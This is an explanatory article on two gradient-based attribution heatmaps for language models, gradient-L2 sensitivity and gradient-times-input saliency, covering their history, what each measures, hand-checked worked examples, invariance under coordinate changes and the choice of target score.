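# Gradient-times-input saliency and gradient-L2 sensitivity: what each attribution heatmap measures

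## Background: two heatmaps from one backward pass

An attribution heatmap colours each word, or piece of a word, in a text by how much it mattered to a language model's output. People who build or study these models use heatmaps to look for the part of an input that led to a particular answer. Gradient-L2 and gradient-times-input are two of the most common kinds, and among those that need the least compute. Both start from the same calculation inside the model, but they can give the same word completely different scores.

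Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* of how the two heatmaps can disagree. They trained BERT, a language model, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, then drew heatmaps for one such sentence with four methods. The token "eastwood" had the highest score in the sentence under gradient-L2 and the lowest under gradient-times-input. A third method, integrated gradients, which averages gradients over a range of inputs, put it somewhere in the middle. Bastings and colleagues point out that a developer who suspects the model has learned to associate particular names with a label would probably be unsure whether this example supports the suspicion or counts against it.

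Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, so the lowest score means something different in each. A gradient-L2 score cannot be negative, and the lowest one belongs to the token to which the output is least sensitive. A gradient-times-input score can be negative, so the token with the lowest one may be the strongest evidence against the label.

### From text to a single number

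A language model computes with vectors, so the text must first become vectors. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model has a table with one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry, and it replaces each token with its row. That row is the token embedding, written x_i for the i-th token. It has d coordinates, where d is 768 in the standard version of BERT.

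Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe what happens next in the kind of model that writes text. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector at every position. At the end the model multiplies the last vector by another matrix and gets one raw score for each vocabulary entry. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

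p_w = exp(z_w) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and V is the size of the vocabulary. With three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again, so each token in a long answer is a separate prediction with its own logits. In a sentiment classifier, the logits stand for labels rather than possible next tokens.

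A heatmap has to explain one number, the target score s. The simplest choice for s is the logit of the token or label the model predicted.

### One backward pass, two scores

Take one coordinate of one embedding and nudge it by a tiny amount. The target score moves too, by some multiple of the nudge, and that multiple is the slope of s with respect to the coordinate. The token gradient g_i is the list of all d slopes for token i:

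g_i = (∂s/∂x_i1, ∂s/∂x_i2, …, ∂s/∂x_id)

Backpropagation finds all these slopes together, whereas finding them by nudging would take a separate run of the model for every coordinate of every token. A forward pass computes s and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass then works layer by layer from s to the embeddings, combining the slopes of the individual steps by the chain rule. Training uses the same procedure, but starts from the loss, a measure of the model's error, in order to adjust the weights. To draw a heatmap, backpropagation usually starts from the prediction itself, as the teaching text *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) points out, and the weights stay unchanged.

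Computing the gradient takes much less computation than the obvious alternative, ablation, which blanks out one token at a time and reruns the model to see what changes. Ablation takes n + 1 forward passes for a text of n tokens, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens needs 2,001. The gradient takes one forward and one backward pass whatever the length, and a single line of code in a framework such as TensorFlow.

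At this point there is a vector g_i for every token, and a heatmap needs one number per token. The gradient-L2 score is the Euclidean length of the vector:

‖g_i‖ = √(g_i1² + g_i2² + … + g_id²)

It measures how strongly the target score would react to a small change in the token's embedding. The gradient-times-input score is the dot product of the gradient with the embedding:

g_i · x_i = g_i1 x_i1 + g_i2 x_i2 + … + g_id x_id

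It estimates how much the token, as it stands, adds to the target score or takes away from it.

The two heatmaps can rank tokens differently, as an invented example with two-coordinate embeddings shows. Token A has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 3), so its gradient-L2 score is about 3.04 and its gradient-times-input score is 1 − 3 = −2. Token B has the embedding (4, 1) and the gradient (1, 0), so its gradient-L2 score is 1 and its gradient-times-input score is 4. Token A ranks first by gradient-L2 and last by gradient-times-input. "Eastwood" in the BERT example followed the same pattern, with 768 coordinates instead of two.

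### Where the two scores came from

The gradient approach began with image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know which pixels a network relied on when it named the object in a photograph. They started with a linear model, in which the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight shows how important it is. A deep network is not linear overall, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. They interpreted a large gradient as marking a pixel that needs only a small change to move the class score a lot. For colour images, they took the largest absolute gradient across each pixel's colour channels and did not yet use the L2 norm. They called the result a saliency map.

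Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, carried the idea over to text. They trained small recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence word by word, to judge sentiment. Then they took the absolute value of every slope and drew a grid with one row per word and one column per embedding dimension. In "I hate the movie" all three of their networks had their largest slopes at "hate". (Bastings and colleagues list papers from 2018 and 2019 that reduced the vector to one number per token with the L2 norm.)

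One of Li and colleagues' test sentences was "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the simplest network, the large gradients all fell on the second clause. The network confidently labelled that clause positive on its own, yet it correctly labelled the whole sentence very negative. The first clause must therefore have contributed heavily to the label despite its small gradients. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives are perhaps only a rough approximation to what each word contributes.

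Gradient-times-input was applied to text slightly earlier than the plain gradient. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) used it to find the most informative sentences in film reviews. They represented each word as a vector as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that word's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the word's embedding. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to that 1 is exactly g_i · x_i, which is the rate at which the output changes as the word's whole embedding is scaled up or down. Unlike the present-day version, theirs explained a loss computed with a deliberately wrong label and discarded the sign. When they scored whole sentences with this method, a separate classifier that saw only the top-scoring 20% was right 82.8% of the time, compared with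 83.0% on full reviews and 73.2% on randomly chosen sentences.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, arrived at the product differently, while working on images and DNA sequences. They described it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero, which treats the network as linear between the actual input and zero. They also reported that it made saliency maps look substantially better. But they preferred DeepLIFT, the method the paper was written to introduce, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. In their DNA experiment, where the positive class required two patterns to appear together, DeepLIFT found both but gradient-times-input missed one.

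### One word, two quantities

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use an investment example to explain why the two scores differ in kind. A person has two investments, and their capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The next dollar should go into the second, because its slope is almost ten times as large. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for only $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the slope a "local attribution" and the slope times the amount a "global attribution", which measures an input's effect against a baseline of zero. Gradient-times-input gives that effect exactly in this linear example but only estimates it in a deep network.

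These names are now confusing, because interpretability researchers mostly use "local explanation" for an account of a single prediction, and both heatmaps are local in that sense. Bastings and Filippova proposed better names, drawing on later work by Ancona's group. They call the first quantity sensitivity, meaning how much a change in the input changes the output, and the second saliency, meaning the effect of each input word on the prediction. A model can be very sensitive to changes at a position even when the word there had little effect on the prediction.

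The trouble is that "saliency" already had a meaning, and in fact more than one.

| Work | Size of the gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues | saliency | not used |
| Denil and colleagues | not used | saliency (sign dropped) |
| Li and colleagues | saliency | not used |
| Ancona and colleagues | local attribution | global attribution |
| Bastings and Filippova | sensitivity | saliency |
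| Ferrando and colleagues | sensitivity | importance estimate |

The confusion involves the concepts as well as their names. Li and colleagues, in a single sentence, describe the absolute slope as both the sensitiveness of the decision and a measure of how much a dimension contributes to it. Denil and colleagues computed the product but justified it with Simonyan and colleagues' argument about which inputs need the least change, which concerns sensitivity. Even after the 2020 proposal, Bastings, Filippova and their co-authors went back to calling the whole family "salience methods" in the paper with the "eastwood" example. So a reader has to check the formula to know what a "saliency map" shows. "Contribution" is a safer word for what gradient-times-input is meant to estimate, since few people would use it for a bare slope.

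Ancona and colleagues thought that an explanation should usually give the second quantity. But when Bastings and colleagues planted telltale tokens in training data, gradient-L2 was the better method for finding them in BERT.

### Who draws these maps, and why

Bastings and Filippova observe that papers often leave the intended user unstated, and that this user is typically a model developer. Developers are looking for faults, so they want to know what the model actually used, whether or not the answer looks sensible. Students now learn attribution too. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a unit in a university course on the internals of neural networks, presents it as the way to answer "Which inputs matter?" But making a gradient map requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means working at the company that owns the model or using one with downloadable weights.

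Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) is a free program that draws both maps in a web browser, and it produced the "eastwood" heatmaps. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues extended it to models that write text in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024), with built-in support for Gemma (Google's family of downloadable models), Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2. The user selects part of the model's answer, and LIT colours everything that came before it. Tenney and colleagues chose gradient-L2 and gradient-times-input because both are fast enough for interactive work with large models. They caution that most such methods do not causally predict what a model will do, and serve as heuristics for where to look.

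The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) offers the two scores side by side as "salience" methods. Its tutorial, *Salience Maps for Text*, explains that gradient-times-input is signed and gradient-L2 is not, and warns that the same sentence can get dramatically different scores. A beginners' exercise from Google for Gemma is less precise. It uses gradient-L2 and describes the score as the magnitude of each token's influence on the output, which readers could easily mistake for the token's contribution.

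The worked case in that exercise, which Tenney and colleagues also use, shows a typical everyday use. A developer has written a prompt for recommending dishes with Gemma, starting with a few solved examples. A diner likes cheese and can't eat eggs. Gemma generates a note that quiche Lorraine contains eggs, then recommends it anyway. The developer selects the recommendation, and the map shows a strong colour on a line in one of the solved examples, about an onion soup containing the onions that example's customer dislikes. That line is correct, but the next one, "You have to try it", is a copy-and-paste error. When the developer changes it to "Avoid", Gemma's advice on the quiche also becomes "Avoid". This second run is the evidence against the faulty line, since the strong colour was on the line above it.

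## What each score measures

Both heatmaps get their meaning from the first-order estimate, which treats the model as a straight line around the current input. Suppose token i's embedding changes from x_i to x_i + δ, where δ is a list of d steps, one per coordinate, and the rest of the text stays the same. The estimated change in the target score is each slope times the step along its coordinate, added up:

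change in s ≈ g_i · δ

The estimate is reliable when δ is short. The two scores come from using different values of δ in this formula. Gradient-L2 uses a short step in the direction that changes s the most, while gradient-times-input uses one long step from x_i to zero.

### Gradient-L2: the largest effect of a small change

A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and a cosine always lies between −1 and 1. This gives the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

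|g_i · δ| ≤ ‖g_i‖ ‖δ‖

The two sides are equal when δ points along the gradient or directly against it. So among all steps of length 1, the largest first-order change in s is ‖g_i‖, which is the gradient-L2 score. This score is a rate of change per unit of step length. A step of length 0.01 changes s by at most about 0.01 ‖g_i‖, but a step of length 1 may be too large for the first-order approximation to be accurate.

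The gradient-L2 score has no sign because, to first order, if a small step raises s, the opposite step lowers it by the same amount. A high score on "hate" therefore doesn't show whether the word supports or opposes the predicted label.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive the same kind of quantity for image classifiers in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They consider an attacker who chooses the step to change the label while altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. They point out that the gradient's length appears only because the attacker can match every coordinate of the step to the gradient, so that the small effects add up. With random noise, those effects would mostly cancel, so a random step typically has an effect √d times smaller than the worst case, or about 28 times smaller for BERT's 768 coordinates.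 That factor is the same for every token, so gradient-L2 ranks tokens correctly for random steps as well as for steps chosen by an attacker. In their experiments, the average size of the gradients closely tracked how easily an attacker could fool the network.

Other ways of limiting the step lead to other norms. If no single coordinate may move by more than ε, the best step moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases s. The change in s is then ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, the L1 norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, proves this case with Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz. If instead the absolute changes in all the coordinates may add up to at most ε, the best step moves only the steepest coordinate, and s changes by ε times the largest absolute slope, the maximum norm.

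The choice of norm can change how tokens rank. A token with gradient (3, 0) scores higher than one with gradient (2, 2) under the L2 norm (3 versus 2.83) and the maximum norm (3 versus 2), but lower under the L1 norm (3 versus 4). Limiting how much each coordinate can change makes sense for an image, where a coordinate is a visible pixel, but is harder to justify for an embedding, whose separate coordinates usually mean nothing to a reader.

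*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses gradient-L2 to measure how much tokens far back in a text can still affect a model's predictions at the end. Its target score is the sum of all the logits, averaged over the last 20 positions, and it reports an average gradient-L2 score for each distance. Gradient-L2 suits this question, which is about sensitivity.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, ask why a model gives different answers to two prompts that mean the same thing. They bound the change in the next token's log-probability by the length of the gradient times the distance between the two prompts' internal vectors. In Llama 3.2 3B, that distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the bound grew with it. They offer the high bound as an explanation of prompt sensitivity, but a high bound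 is compatible with no change at all, since the difference between the vectors may be perpendicular to the gradient. A low bound does guarantee a small change, as far as the first-order estimate holds. Their experimental evidence is more convincing. The bound correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, and forcing the distance to zero at a chosen layer made the model less sensitive.

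Liu and Chu also describe the length of the gradient as the "overall contribution" of the input to the log-probability. This is the mix-up of sensitivity and contribution again, and adding up the scores shows what is wrong with it. The squared slopes of one token sum to its squared gradient-L2 score, by the definition of length. The squared scores of all the tokens then sum to the squared length of the whole gradient:

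‖g_1‖² + ‖g_2‖² + … + ‖g_n‖² = ‖g‖²

The target score s does not appear in this equation. A gradient-L2 map divides up the steepness of the model at this input, so two inputs with very different values of s could have the same map. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that detects cars. Its sensitivity map shows what would make an image more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) likewise notes that, for text classifiers, the squared length of the gradient is not directly related to the amount of evidence for a category.

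### Gradient-times-input: an estimate of removal

Now let the step take the whole embedding to zero, so that δ = −x_i. The estimated change in s is −g_i · x_i, or in other words:

s with x_i in place − s with x_i set to zero ≈ g_i · x_i

A positive gradient-times-input score predicts that s would fall without the token, and a negative one predicts that s would rise. Ablation with a zero vector, which Bastings and Filippova list as a separate method, would measure this change exactly. Zero is only one possible baseline for a missing token, and others give different scores.

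The accuracy of the linear approximation depends on the terms it leaves out. In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) extend the expansion to second order, which adds two kinds of terms that gradient-times-input omits. Some involve only one input, because the model's response to that input curves, and these clearly belong to that input. Others involve two inputs at once, and Deng and colleagues argue that these should be shared between those two inputs only.

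A linear model has no higher-order terms for gradient-times-input to drop. Suppose s = w_1 · x_1 + w_2 · x_2 + … + w_n · x_n, with a fixed weight vector for each position. The gradient at token i is w_i, so the token's score is w_i · x_i, and the scores add up to s, a property called completeness. If the model also has a constant term b, the scores add up to s − b, because b doesn't depend on any token.

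Montavon and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear networks in which multiplying the whole input by any positive number t also multiplies the output by t. Networks of ReLU units (which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero) have this property if they have no constant terms. The property can be written as s(tx) = t s(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives the sum of the gradient-times-input scores on the left and s(x) on the right, so the two are equal. Transformers do not have this property, so their scores generally don't add up to the output.

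Completeness concerns only the total, so individual scores can be wrong even when their sum is exact. For example, if a = 3 and b = 1, then s = ReLU(a − b) = 2. The slopes with respect to a and b are 1 and −1, so the scores are 3 and −1, which sum to 2. But setting a to zero reduces s by 2, not by the 3 implied by its score.

The investment example from Ancona and colleagues is linear and has no constant, so both scores are exact. The second investment has a slope of 10, compared with 1.05 for the first, so it accounts for about 99% of the squared length of the gradient, but it contributes under 9% of the final capital. The investor needs the gradient share to judge the effect of the next dollar, and the capital share to see how much each investment has contributed so far.

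Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) generalize this in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. They judge an explanation by how well its dot product with a change to the input predicts the effect on the model's output. Their measure, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual effects. The best explanation depends on which changes are tested. For tiny changes to one coordinate at a time, it approaches the plain gradient. For changes that set one coordinate to zero, the best explanation multiplied by the input equals the actual effect of zeroing that coordinate. Gradient-times-input approximates this product and equals it when the model is linear. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the two types of explanation should be compared separately because they capture different things.

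### A three-token example

A linear model with three input tokens and two-coordinate embeddings can be checked by hand. It has no constant term, so s is the sum of the three dot products, which is 1.

| | Embedding x | Gradient g | Gradient-L2 | Gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Token 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 |
| Token 3 | (−1, 2) | (2, 0.5) | 2.06 | −1 |

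Token 1 has the highest gradient-L2 score and contributes nothing. Changing the embeddings and recomputing s confirms both.

A step of length 0.1 in the direction that raises s fastest moves token 1 from (2, 0) to (2, 0.1) and raises s from 1 to 1.3. A step of the same length raises s to about 1.14 for token 2 and about 1.21 for token 3. Each rise is one tenth of that token's gradient-L2 score.

Next, we set each embedding to zero, one at a time. Without token 1, s stays at 1. Without token 2, it falls to −1, a drop of 2. Without token 3, it rises to 2, because that token was lowering s. In each case, the drop in s equals the token's gradient-times-input score, counting a rise as a negative drop.

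Token 1 is highly sensitive but contributes little because its embedding lies entirely along the first coordinate, where the model's slope is zero. The slope is steep along the second coordinate, where the embedding is zero. A different token in the same position, with the embedding (2, 1), would add 3 to the target score.

A developer who saw only the gradient-L2 map might delete token 1 expecting the output to change, and find that it doesn't. If they saw only the gradient-times-input map, they might dismiss token 1 as irrelevant and miss that a small change there has the greatest effect.

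### Length and angle

The cosine formula from the start of the section connects the two scores directly:

g_i · x_i = ‖g_i‖ ‖x_i‖ cos θ_i

Here θ_i is the angle between the token's gradient and its embedding. Gradient-times-input is the gradient-L2 score multiplied by the length of the embedding and the cosine of θ_i. In the example above, token 1 has a cosine of 0 because its gradient is at right angles to its embedding. Token 2 has a cosine of 1, so its score equals the product of the gradient and embedding lengths, which is the maximum for those lengths. Token 3 has long vectors but a cosine of only −0.22.

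The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the embedding determines the sign of the gradient-times-input score and can greatly affect its size. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about ±0.04. Gradients and embeddings in a trained model are not random, but their dot product can still be small if large positive and negative terms cancel across hundreds of coordinates. A modest rotation of the gradient may then flip the sign of the dot product while leaving the gradient-L2 score almost unchanged.

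Gradient-times-input also depends on the length of the token's embedding. A token's row in the embedding table is the same in every prompt and for every target score, so if "cheese" has a long embedding, gradient-times-input scales up its score wherever it occurs.

This may be less arbitrary than it sounds. In *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022) studied skip-gram, an older method that learns a word's vector from the words that appear near it. They found that the squared length of a vector encodes how informative the word is, measured by how far the mix of words near it differs from the mix in the language as a whole. A word that appears next to almost anything scores low on this measure and gets a short vector. The pattern held after they removed the effects of word frequency, and they argue that the theory extends to language models.

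Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024), in *NormXLogit*, tested whether embedding length alone can identify the important tokens in a prediction. They trained Llama 2, DeBERTa and BERT further on four tasks: judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, matching questions to answers, and rating how similar two sentences are. They ranked each input's tokens by embedding length, removed or masked a share of the top-ranked tokens, and measured how much the model's output worsened. For comparison, they did the same with tokens in random order.

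Removing tokens in order of embedding length beat removing them in random order in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task. On sentiment with Llama 2, removing the tokens with the longest embeddings lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.299 on average, compared with 0.256 for random tokens. Both exceptions were with Llama 2. Length was about equal to random order on sentence inference (0.420 against 0.421) and slightly worse on question matching (0.272 against 0.284). Length did best on sentence similarity. Abbasi and colleagues think this is because the pairs of short sentences in that data often begin alike and differ in a rarer word near the end, and rarer words tend to have longer embeddings.

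They also compared length with gradient scores. These results need care because the comparison used L1 variants of the two scores, which sum absolute values over the coordinates, so gradient-times-input has no sign. Length alone, which needs no gradient, did better than the gradient-times-input variant in five of the twelve combinations. That variant did better than the plain gradient variant in eleven. Multiplying by the embedding seems to help, perhaps partly because it favours informative words.

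The NormXLogit method deliberately uses embedding length. It applies the model's output layer to each token's own final vector, takes the logit of the predicted label, and multiplies it by the length of the token's original embedding. Including the length improved the results in eight combinations, made no difference in one and made them worse in three, so length is a useful but unreliable hint about importance. When a gradient-times-input map shows a strong colour on a rare word, it is therefore worth checking the other factors. The word may have a high score because the model's slope is steep there, or mainly because its embedding is long.

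### When the coordinates change

The numbers in an embedding depend on a coordinate system that is more or less an accident of training. If all the embeddings were rewritten in different coordinates and the next layer were adjusted to undo the change, the model would give the same output for every text. Ideally, the heatmap would stay the same too. The three-token model shows that each of the two scores stays the same under some coordinate changes but not others. In every row below, the model's weights compensate for the change, so s is still 1.

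| Change to every embedding | Gradient-L2, tokens 1 to 3 | Gradient-times-input, tokens 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1.41, 2.06 | 0, 2, −1 |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 3, 1.41, 2.06 | 0, 2, −1 |
| Multiply the second coordinate by 10 | 0.3, 1.00, 2.00 | 0, 2, −1 |
| Add (1, 1) | 3, 1.41, 2.06 | 3, 4, 1.5 |

Rotations are harmless to both scores, because they change neither lengths nor angles. (The L1 variant does not have this protection: a gradient of (3, 0) has an L1 norm of 3, and after a turn of 45 degrees it has one of 4.24.)

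Stretching one coordinate can change the gradient-L2 ranking, because a slope depends on the units of its input. Making the second coordinate ten times as long makes the slope along it a tenth as steep, and token 1 falls from the most sensitive token to the least. Similarly, if the investor records the first investment in thousands of dollars, its slope rises from 1.05 to 1,050, above the second investment's 10. The investments are the same, but the first slope now measures the effect of an extra $1,000 instead of an extra $1. Even a uniform stretch, which preserves the ranking, changes the size of every score, so raw gradient-L2 scores from two models are not comparable.

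The dot product doesn't change when the embeddings are stretched or put through any other invertible linear change. If a matrix A multiplies every embedding, the next layer must first apply the inverse of A to keep the model's output the same. By the chain rule, the gradient then includes that inverse, which cancels A in the dot product. The first investment is now 100 units with a slope of 1,050, and it still contributes $105,000.

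Shifting every embedding by a fixed vector m leaves the slopes, and therefore gradient-L2, unchanged. But it changes each gradient-times-input score by g_i · m, which differs from token to token. In the last row of the table, token 1's score rises from 0 to 3, and token 3 changes from evidence against to evidence in favour. The scores now sum to 8.5, and a new constant term of −7.5 in the model brings s back to 1.

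Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, regard gradient-times-input's dependence on which pixel value counts as zero as a serious fault. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Then they made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and adjusted only the constants in the first layer to compensate. Both networks had the same weights, predictions and accuracy (98.3%). Their gradient maps were also identical, but their gradient-times-input maps differed. Kindermans and colleagues propose that any trustworthy method should give the same map for both networks, a requirement they call input invariance.

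They also showed that a person could exploit the weakness. They drew a cat by hand and calculated the shift that would make the gradient-times-input map of one digit look like the drawing. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The map then showed a cat, although the network's classification of the digit did not change.

Gradient-times-input can be reasonably defended here because the score estimates the effect of setting an input to zero, and the shift changes which colour zero represents. Zero is black, like the background, in the first network and white, like the pen strokes, in the second. In the second network, the whitest strokes therefore automatically score zero, while the background does not. The first map is a fair estimate for comparison with a black image, and the second for comparison with a white one. On this view the method is sound, but anyone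 reading a map has to know which colour zero represents.

No word in a text model has the zero vector as its embedding, and the kind of shift Kindermans and colleagues describe is possible in ordinary models. BERT, for example, adds a position vector to each token embedding before the first layer. If we add any vector m to all the token embeddings and subtract it from all the position vectors, the sums don't change. A sentiment classifier built on the altered BERT would give each review the same output as before, but its gradient-times-input maps could look quite different. Kindermans and colleagues note that a person would spot the cat at once, but that it is unclear how anyone would notice the same problem in a language model.

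### The question behind each score

Abbasi and colleagues use the sentence "The movie is mediocre, maybe even bad" to illustrate a difficulty with removing words one at a time. Suppose a classifier labels the sentence negative and the target score is the logit of that label. Gradient-L2 shows where a slight change to a word's embedding could move the logit most. Gradient-times-input measures how much the logit would drop if one word's embedding went to zero and the gradient stayed the same.

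Neither score measures how much "mediocre" and "bad" contribute together. Erasing either word may barely affect the prediction, because the other still supports it, while erasing both would leave nothing negative in the sentence. Adding their separate scores does not solve the problem. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient-times-input and four related methods can predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. One number per input cannot record what two inputs do jointly. A developer has to remove both words and run the model again to measure their combined effect.

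## Choosing the output to explain

Both heatmaps measure slopes of a target score, so the same model and text can give a different map for every target. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, show how much the maps can differ, using the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". When they explained "barking" on its own with gradient-times-input, the last word, "from", stood out. It matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it fits "crying" or "walking" just as well. When they explained why GPT-2 predicts "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" stood out, and when they compared "barking" with "walking", "stop" stood out.

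A language model picks each token from tens of thousands, and the pick has to fit the grammar, the topic and the tone all at once. The target score decides which part of that choice the map explains. The usual candidates are the token's logit, its probability, the logarithm of its probability, the training loss, and the difference between two logits. (Methods called Jacobian Scopes can also explain the whole distribution over next tokens.)

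### What softmax does to the gradient

Write ∇z_w for a prompt token's gradient when the target is the logit of vocabulary entry w. If the target is the logit of the predicted token y, the gradient is simply ∇z_y, and the rest of the vocabulary plays no part. The log-probability brings the rest in. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives:

log p_y = z_y − log(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

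The slope of the logarithm of a sum is the slope of the sum divided by the sum. Each ∇z_w therefore gets the weight exp(z_w) divided by the total, which is p_w:

∇log p_y = ∇z_y − (p_1 ∇z_1 + p_2 ∇z_2 + … + p_V ∇z_V)

This is the gradient of y's logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. So the log-probability is already a comparison. Since the probabilities sum to 1, y's own share of the average cancels against the first term, which leaves a sum over the alternatives:

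∇log p_y = sum over all w ≠ y of p_w (∇z_y − ∇z_w)

Each bracketed term is the gradient of a contrastive target, the logit of y minus the logit of one alternative. A log-probability map combines all these contrasts, with the most weight on the most likely alternatives.

The weights add up to 1 − p_y, so the whole gradient shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1. This matters less for a single map than it might seem. The shrinkage comes from a factor that all the prompt tokens share, so their ranking survives and a colour scale fitted to the largest score hides the change. It matters more when comparing the scores of two predictions or adding them up. In the low-precision arithmetic of many large models, very small scores may also be partly rounding error. (Gradients can fade inside the network too, and no choice of target cures that.)

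The gradient of the probability p_y is p_y times the gradient of the log-probability, so it approaches zero as p_y approaches 0 or 1. For a single output token, the probability and log-probability therefore give the same map once both maps are scaled. The training loss for a known next token is −log p_y, so its gradient is the log-probability gradient with every sign reversed.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the same formulas for image classifiers. In preliminary tests with Grad-CAM, which draws heatmaps from gradients at a late layer of an image network, probability and log-probability maps were hard to tell apart, as expected from the common factor. The two targets gave different maps in a variant that collects gradients over a series of inputs, because p_y changes from one input to the next and the factor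 is no longer shared.

### Three prompt tokens and three possible next words

A small example shows how much the target can matter. A linear model has a vocabulary of three entries with logits 2, 1 and 0, so their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prompt has three tokens, A, B and C, and each adds something to every logit:

| Prompt token | First entry | Second entry | Third entry |
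|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Total (logit) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The model predicts the first entry. These are the gradient-times-input scores for that prediction under each target:

| Target score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Log-probability | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Probability | 0 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Training loss | 0 | −0.33 | −0.09 |
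| Logit minus the second entry's logit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit minus the third entry's logit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If each token's embedding is the single number 1, its gradient equals its contribution, and the gradient-L2 scores are the absolute values of these contributions. So both maps change in the same way here.

Token A has the highest score in the logit map, 3, but it raises all three logits equally, so deleting it changes none of the probabilities. B separates the first two entries. Without it, their logits tie at 1, and the probability of the first falls from 0.67 to 0.42. B ranks first or ties for first under every target except the raw logit. C lowers the predicted entry's logit, which makes it look like evidence against the prediction, but it lowers the third entry's logit by more and so helps the prediction slightly.

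One advantage of the logit and the two contrasts over the log-probability is that their scores add up to the target in this linear model (2, 1 and 2). The log-probability scores add up to 0.42, but removing all three tokens would lower the log-probability by 0.69. Completeness fails here because softmax is not linear, although everything before it is.

### Why a single logit is a weak target

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that any classifier could contain any amount of what token A contributes. Adding the value of a function g of the input to every logit leaves every probability unchanged for every input, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The loss and its gradient also stay the same, but the gradient of each logit gains the gradient of g, which can be anything. Srinivas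 and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own.

In the example, let g take 3 away for token A and add 5 for token C. The contributions of A become (0, 0, 0), those of C become (3, 3, 2), and the logits become 4, 3 and 2. The probabilities are still 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. But C now leads the logit map with a score of 3, and A has dropped to zero. The contrastive scores haven't moved, because the added term cancels in the subtraction:

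(z_y + g) − (z_f + g) = z_y − z_f

Here f is the chosen alternative, often called the foil. The log-probability scores haven't moved either, since no probability changed.

The alteration is easy to make in a language model. The last step multiplies the final vector h by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, so adding the same vector v to every row adds the same amount, v · h, to every logit. This doesn't change the model's answers.

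*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) tested an alteration of this kind on a real image classifier, VGG19. The altered network's logit heatmaps highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, whatever class the network assigned. The heatmaps for probabilities did not change.

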